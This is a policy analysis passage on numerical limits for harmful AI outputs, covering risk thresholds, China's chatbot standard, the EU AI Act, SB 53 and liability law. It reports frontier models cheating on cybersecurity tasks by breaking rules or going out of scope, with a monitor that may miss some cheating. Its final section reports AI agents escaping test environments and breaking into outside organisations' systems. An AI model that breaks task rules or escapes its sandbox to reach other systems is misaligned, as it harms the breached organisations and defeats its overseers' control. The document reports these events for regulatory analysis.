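The UK AI Security Institute counts cheating on cybersecurity tasks both by run and by individual action. It defines cheating as breaking the rules or going outside the task's scope. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that models cheated in up to 14.1% of their 475 runs each. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6%, or about 60 runs. If each run had 100 actions and each cheating run contained one forbidden action, its rate per action would be about 0.13%. The Institute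 describes its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cheating.

### Whether companies should publish a risk limit

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that companies state directly how much risk is too much. For example, a company could promise that its system will raise the probability of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by no more than a set number of percentage points. This threshold specifies both the severity of the harm and how much more likely the harm can become compared with a world without the system.

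They don't yet recommend basing release decisions mainly on such numbers, because risk estimates are unreliable. Instead, they recommend that a company define a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They also argue that regulators, rather than companies, are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

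A company could derive a limit on harmful answers from a risk threshold in a similar way. Suppose it will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its model helps someone carry out an attack that kills more than 50 people. It estimates that 100 people a year will seriously try to get such help, and that each person who gets it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying out the attack. Then each person's chance of getting help must be at most about 1 in 1,000. If each person makes 50 independent attempts, the chance per attempt must be at most about 1 in 50,000, which is 2,500 times stricter than xAI's old limit.

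These inputs are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain. If we changed only one, and assumed that a person with the model's help had a 1 in 100,000 chance of carrying out the attack, the limit per attempt would loosen about a hundredfold, to about 1 in 475.

This uncertainty is the main argument for not publishing a number. xAI considers it difficult to predict the probability of particular ways of losing control of a model, and argued in 2025 that AI is harder to assess than aircraft because it has such a huge range of possible uses. OpenAI can't fully study nuclear weapons risks outside a classified setting, and prefers to manage many risks of manipulation by monitoring use after release. A precise number could make the risks seem better understood than they are. It could also encourage a company to concentrate on whatever its chosen test measures, while staff making a broader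 judgement can take account of a flawed test or a surprising result.

A company accepts some risk whenever it releases a model, whether or not it publishes how much. OpenAI and xAI already estimate the probability and severity of harm. Without a published limit, outsiders can't check whether a company applied the same standard to two models or relaxed it for one it badly wanted to release. A company could publish a range and the assumptions behind it, so that critics could dispute a specific estimate, such as 100 attackers, rather than the word "sufficient".

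*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores AI companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from other high-risk industries, such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Like AI companies, aviation regulators can't list every possible failure or estimate tiny probabilities exactly, so they combine numerical limits with a rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe. An AI company could similarly publish a numerical limit and require safeguards that don't depend on its probability estimates being right.

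## The measures written into laws and standards

China sets numerical limits on harmful outputs. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for chatbots and other generative AI services, took effect on 1 November 2025. It requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to contain none of 31 listed risks, which include incitement to overthrow the socialist system, age discrimination, leaked trade secrets and danger to someone's health. A model must also refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

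The questions for the 90% limit come from a bank of at least 2,000. People check the model's answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, software checks its answers to another random sample of at least 1,000, and the model has to reach 90% on both. Each refusal test uses at least 300 questions from a bank of at least 500.

The 90% limit applies to the per-output rate on questions chosen to cover the listed risks, so it doesn't mean that a tenth of ordinary answers may be harmful. It gives every risk the same weight, so a slur about someone's home region counts as much as promoting terrorism. For most services, a refusal passes because it contains none of the risks, so a model could reach 100% by refusing everything if the standard didn't also limit wrongful refusals.

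The "T" in GB/T 45654-2025 marks the standard as recommended rather than mandatory. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance site, such a standard becomes obligatory in practice when regulators refer to it in enforcement. This one is meant to support the filing and testing of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. CSET, the research centre that translated the standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

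### What the Chinese limits permit

The standard compares the measured rate with the limit and requires no particular level of confidence. If every question is equally likely to get a bad answer, a model's chances of passing with 1,000 questions per check are as follows.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing one check | Chance of passing both, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99% | 98% |
| 9% | 88% | 77% |
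| 10% | 53% | 28% |
| 11% | 17% | 3% |
| 12% | 3% | under 0.1% |

A model can pass by luck if it is slightly too harmful, but almost never if it is much too harmful. To show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 10%, a developer could allow at most about 84 bad answers in 1,000, instead of 100.

The limit is much weaker for any single kind of harm. The standard requires at least 50 questions for each of 17 risks that involve political content, violence, false information or discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other 14. A risk with 50 questions makes up 2.5% of a 2,000-question bank. A model could give bad answers to every question about three such risks, or 7.5% of the bank, and still pass almost every time.

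The 14 risks with smaller minimums include seven violations of individual rights, such as defamation, invasion of privacy and endangering someone's physical or mental health. With 20 questions each, these seven make up 7% of the question bank, so a model could fail every question on them and still pass.

This is possible because the minimum numbers add up to only 1,130 questions, and whoever builds the bank chooses the other 870. In a bank of 1,130, those seven risks would make up 12.4% of the questions, and a model that failed on all of them would almost certainly fail the test. Adding 870 questions that the model handles well lowers its failure rate to 7%, much like adding greetings lowered System A's.

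The refusal test doesn't close this gap. Its question bank has to cover only the 17 risks, with at least 20 questions on each, so it may contain none about endangering someone's health. Even if a model answered all 20 forbidden questions on one of the covered risks and refused the rest, it would fail only 4% of a 500-question bank and would pass a 300-question test drawn from that bank about 95% of the time.

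A separate 90% pass mark for each risk would prevent this, but it would require more questions. A model with a true failure rate of 5% on every risk has a 96% chance of passing one 50-question test, but only about a 52% chance of passing all 17 such tests.

### Acceptable risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires companies to decide what risk is acceptable but doesn't give them a number. The European Commission's *Article 9* reproduces the rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must reduce the system's risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". It must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it defined beforehand.

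These duties don't apply yet. A law in force since July 2026 extended the deadlines, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use and 2 August 2028 for those covered by existing product laws.

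SpringLex's *Article 9 Risk management system* notes that the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Expected loss, which multiplies the two, fits this definition most naturally, but the definition doesn't require multiplication. A provider could also use CVaR, or set a separate frequency limit for each class of severity, as aviation does. A per-output rate leaves out severity, so it doesn't measure risk as the Act defines it, but it could still serve as a test metric for a hazard whose failures are all about equally bad.

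Judging the overall risk as well as each separate risk matters because small risks add up. A provider using VaR could report zero for every hazard but a positive figure for the whole system, as in the earlier example of medical advice and self-harm.

Because the provider has to define its thresholds before testing, it can't choose an error rate to fit the results. It can still choose a lax threshold if it can defend it as appropriate to the system's purpose. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. That gives it a reason to examine more than the overall average error rate, though the Act doesn't require a separate limit for each group.

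General-purpose models, such as those behind most chatbots, have separate rules. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, gives providers of the most advanced models one way to comply. Under Measure 4.1, a provider sorts each major risk into measurable tiers based on what the model can do, then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The provider must include a safety margin and may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. OpenAI's tiers and xAI's "margin of security" fit this scheme closely.

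The code lets providers estimate probability and severity in words, such as "unlikely" and "high". One provider could call a 1 in 10 chance unlikely while another reserved the word for 1 in 10,000, and both estimates would be in a permitted format. The code allows any measure that accounts for both probability and severity, but it doesn't require any of them.

The provider also chooses the size of the safety margin, and has to consider how accurate similar assessments have been. Suppose a provider accepts a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of some disaster, and its past estimates have been up to ten times too low. It should release a model only if the estimated yearly chance is at most 1 in 100,000. If it relied on forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues, which were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, it would need an estimate of at most 1 in 500,000.

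Anyone with the test results can check whether a service met China's 90% limit, but the limit may be a poor measure of how dangerous the service is. The EU's approach can cover risks that no set of test questions would reveal, but outsiders will find it harder to show that a provider has broken the rules.

### One large incident or many small ones

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as giving expert help with a chemical or biological weapon. The law requires large developers to publish how they manage these risks, but it sets no maximum probability for them.

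Like OpenAI's threshold, this one leaves out large harms spread over many small incidents. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft of the bill with a threshold of more than 100 people or $1 billion, where the harm arose from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final law halved the number of people but counts fewer kinds of event. The table assumes that the model's part in each harm is on the relevant list.

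| Harm in one year | Reaches SB 53's threshold? | Reaches the earlier draft's? |
|---|---|---|
| One attack that kills 60 people | Yes | No |
| One attack that kills 150 people | Yes | Yes |
| One criminal group's 500 cyberattacks, costing $5 million each | Only if they count as one incident | Yes |
| 1,000 unrelated attacks that kill one person each | No | No |

New York's RAISE Act will soon use the same threshold. The version the governor signed in December 2025 covered harm to at least 100 people, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amended version uses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The amended act also creates an office to which developers and the public can report critical safety incidents. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according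 to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

There is a reasonable case for treating catastrophes separately, because courts can already compensate people for ordinary injuries, but a company that caused a disaster might be unable to pay for it. Scattered harms then depend on other laws, which measure them differently.

### Liability and consumer protection

Negligence law comes closest to using expected loss. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the test into a formula, in a case about a barge that had broken loose. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

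B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L its size. Suppose a filter would cost a chatbot developer $2 million a year, including the cost of wrongful refusals, and would prevent three injuries a year worth $1 million each. By the formula, a developer that didn't install the filter would be negligent. If the filter would prevent only one such injury, the developer wouldn't be negligent and the injured person would get nothing. Courts rarely have such exact figures, and in practice they ask more generally whether the company took reasonable care.

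Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries that a defective product causes, even if it was careful. If a chatbot's dangerous answer counts as a defect, the developer pays the $1 million in the second case. It still has no financial reason to install the filter, because paying for the injury costs less. In this example, negligence and strict liability lead to the same number of injuries but differ in who pays for the residual errors.

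A low error rate is no defence under strict liability. A service that produces 10 million outputs a day and injures someone once per 100 million would cause about 37 injuries a year, and each could lead to a claim. The EU's 2024 product liability directive makes such claims easier there by treating software as a product. Claimants still have to show that the product was defective and caused the injury. American courts often decide whether a design is defective by weighing its risks against the cost of a safer one, which is close to the test for negligence.

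Consumer law can deal with harms too small for anyone to sue over. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may act against an unfair practice if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can be substantial. A federal appeals court accepted this reasoning in 1988 in a case against the pest control company Orkin, which had collected more than $7 million in fees it wasn't owed, in small amounts from many customers.

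If a chatbot's bad advice cost a million people $20 each, the total would be $20 million. That is far below SB 53's threshold, and no single loss would be worth a lawsuit, but the FTC could treat the total as substantial. The FTC also has to consider the benefits, so its unfairness test resembles expected loss with the value of good answers included.

### Error rates for moderation and driving

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that moderate content automatically to publish indicators of accuracy and the possible rate of error, but it sets no limit on that rate. Very large platforms must break these figures down by the EU's 24 official languages. If a chatbot developer had to do the same, System C's problem would be visible, as long as the affected language was one of the 24.

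However, the Act doesn't define the error rate. Suppose a platform has 990 harmful posts. Its filter removes 90 of them, along with 10 harmless posts, and misses the other 900. The platform could report that 10% of its removals were wrong, or that it missed 91% of harmful posts. The first figure is the false discovery rate for removals, which doesn't count the harmful posts that users can still see.

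A 2022 EU regulation on fully automated vehicles measures harm per hour of operation. It suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours, based on accident data for ordinary cars, trucks and buses. The figure is only indicative, and a manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

The limit applies to deaths, not crashes, so a crash that kills five people counts five times as much as one that kills one. It is therefore a limit on expected loss, with deaths as the only harm. Like any limit on a rate, it permits more harm as use grows. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles that each drive 3,000 hours a year could cause three deaths a year within the limit, and a fleet of a million could cause 300.

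For a chatbot that gives 30 outputs in an hour of use, the same limit would allow one death per 300 million outputs, or about 12 deaths a year if the service gives 10 million outputs a day. People might reject this limit for a chatbot even if they accept it for cars, perhaps because automated cars replace human drivers who also kill people. A fair limit for a chatbot would also depend on what its users would do without it.

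### Investigations after AI agents broke into other systems

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments. An OpenAI agent breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office, which found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

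The European Commission could open formal investigations in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The US FTC demanded documents from both companies in October. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The week before, the Trump administration had announced that AI companies must report incidents immediately and fix the problems.

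A handful of events led to these inquiries, which a low failure rate would probably not have prevented. If three of a company's million tests led to break-ins, the rate would be far below the 10% that the Chinese standard allows, but it would hardly reassure the organisations whose systems were breached. Neither the Commission nor the FTC appears to have acted because a measured rate was too high, and neither has a general limit on harmful outputs to enforce.

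Regulators investigating incidents also ask about companies' wider practices. The Commission's requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Some enforcement also starts without a single dramatic event. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Because that case concerns what OpenAI told many people, a published error rate could become evidence of whether its claims were true.

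Reporting duties also depend on single events. Under the EU's code of practice, a provider must send an initial report within a set time of learning that its model was involved in a serious incident.

| What the model helped cause | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
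| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

A cybersecurity breach has a shorter deadline than a death, so the deadlines don't rank harms by severity. They presumably reflect how urgently the authorities may need to respond.

The number of reports depends on a service's size as well as its failure rate, so regulators can't tell from the reports how safe a service's answers are unless the provider also discloses how many answers it gave.

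The EU inquiries also raise the question of which failures count under the AI Act. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that it therefore doesn't cover the break-ins, which happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the lawyers are right, the Act would treat a break-in by an agent being tested differently from one by an agent serving a customer, even if the damage to the victim were the same.

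Enforcement after an incident can also reward companies for checking less, just as a limit on the harmful outputs they find would. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins themselves, and both now face inquiries. A duty to report incidents doesn't remove this incentive, because it covers only the incidents a company knows about. Regulators could reduce the problem by also requiring companies to report how many runs they monitored.
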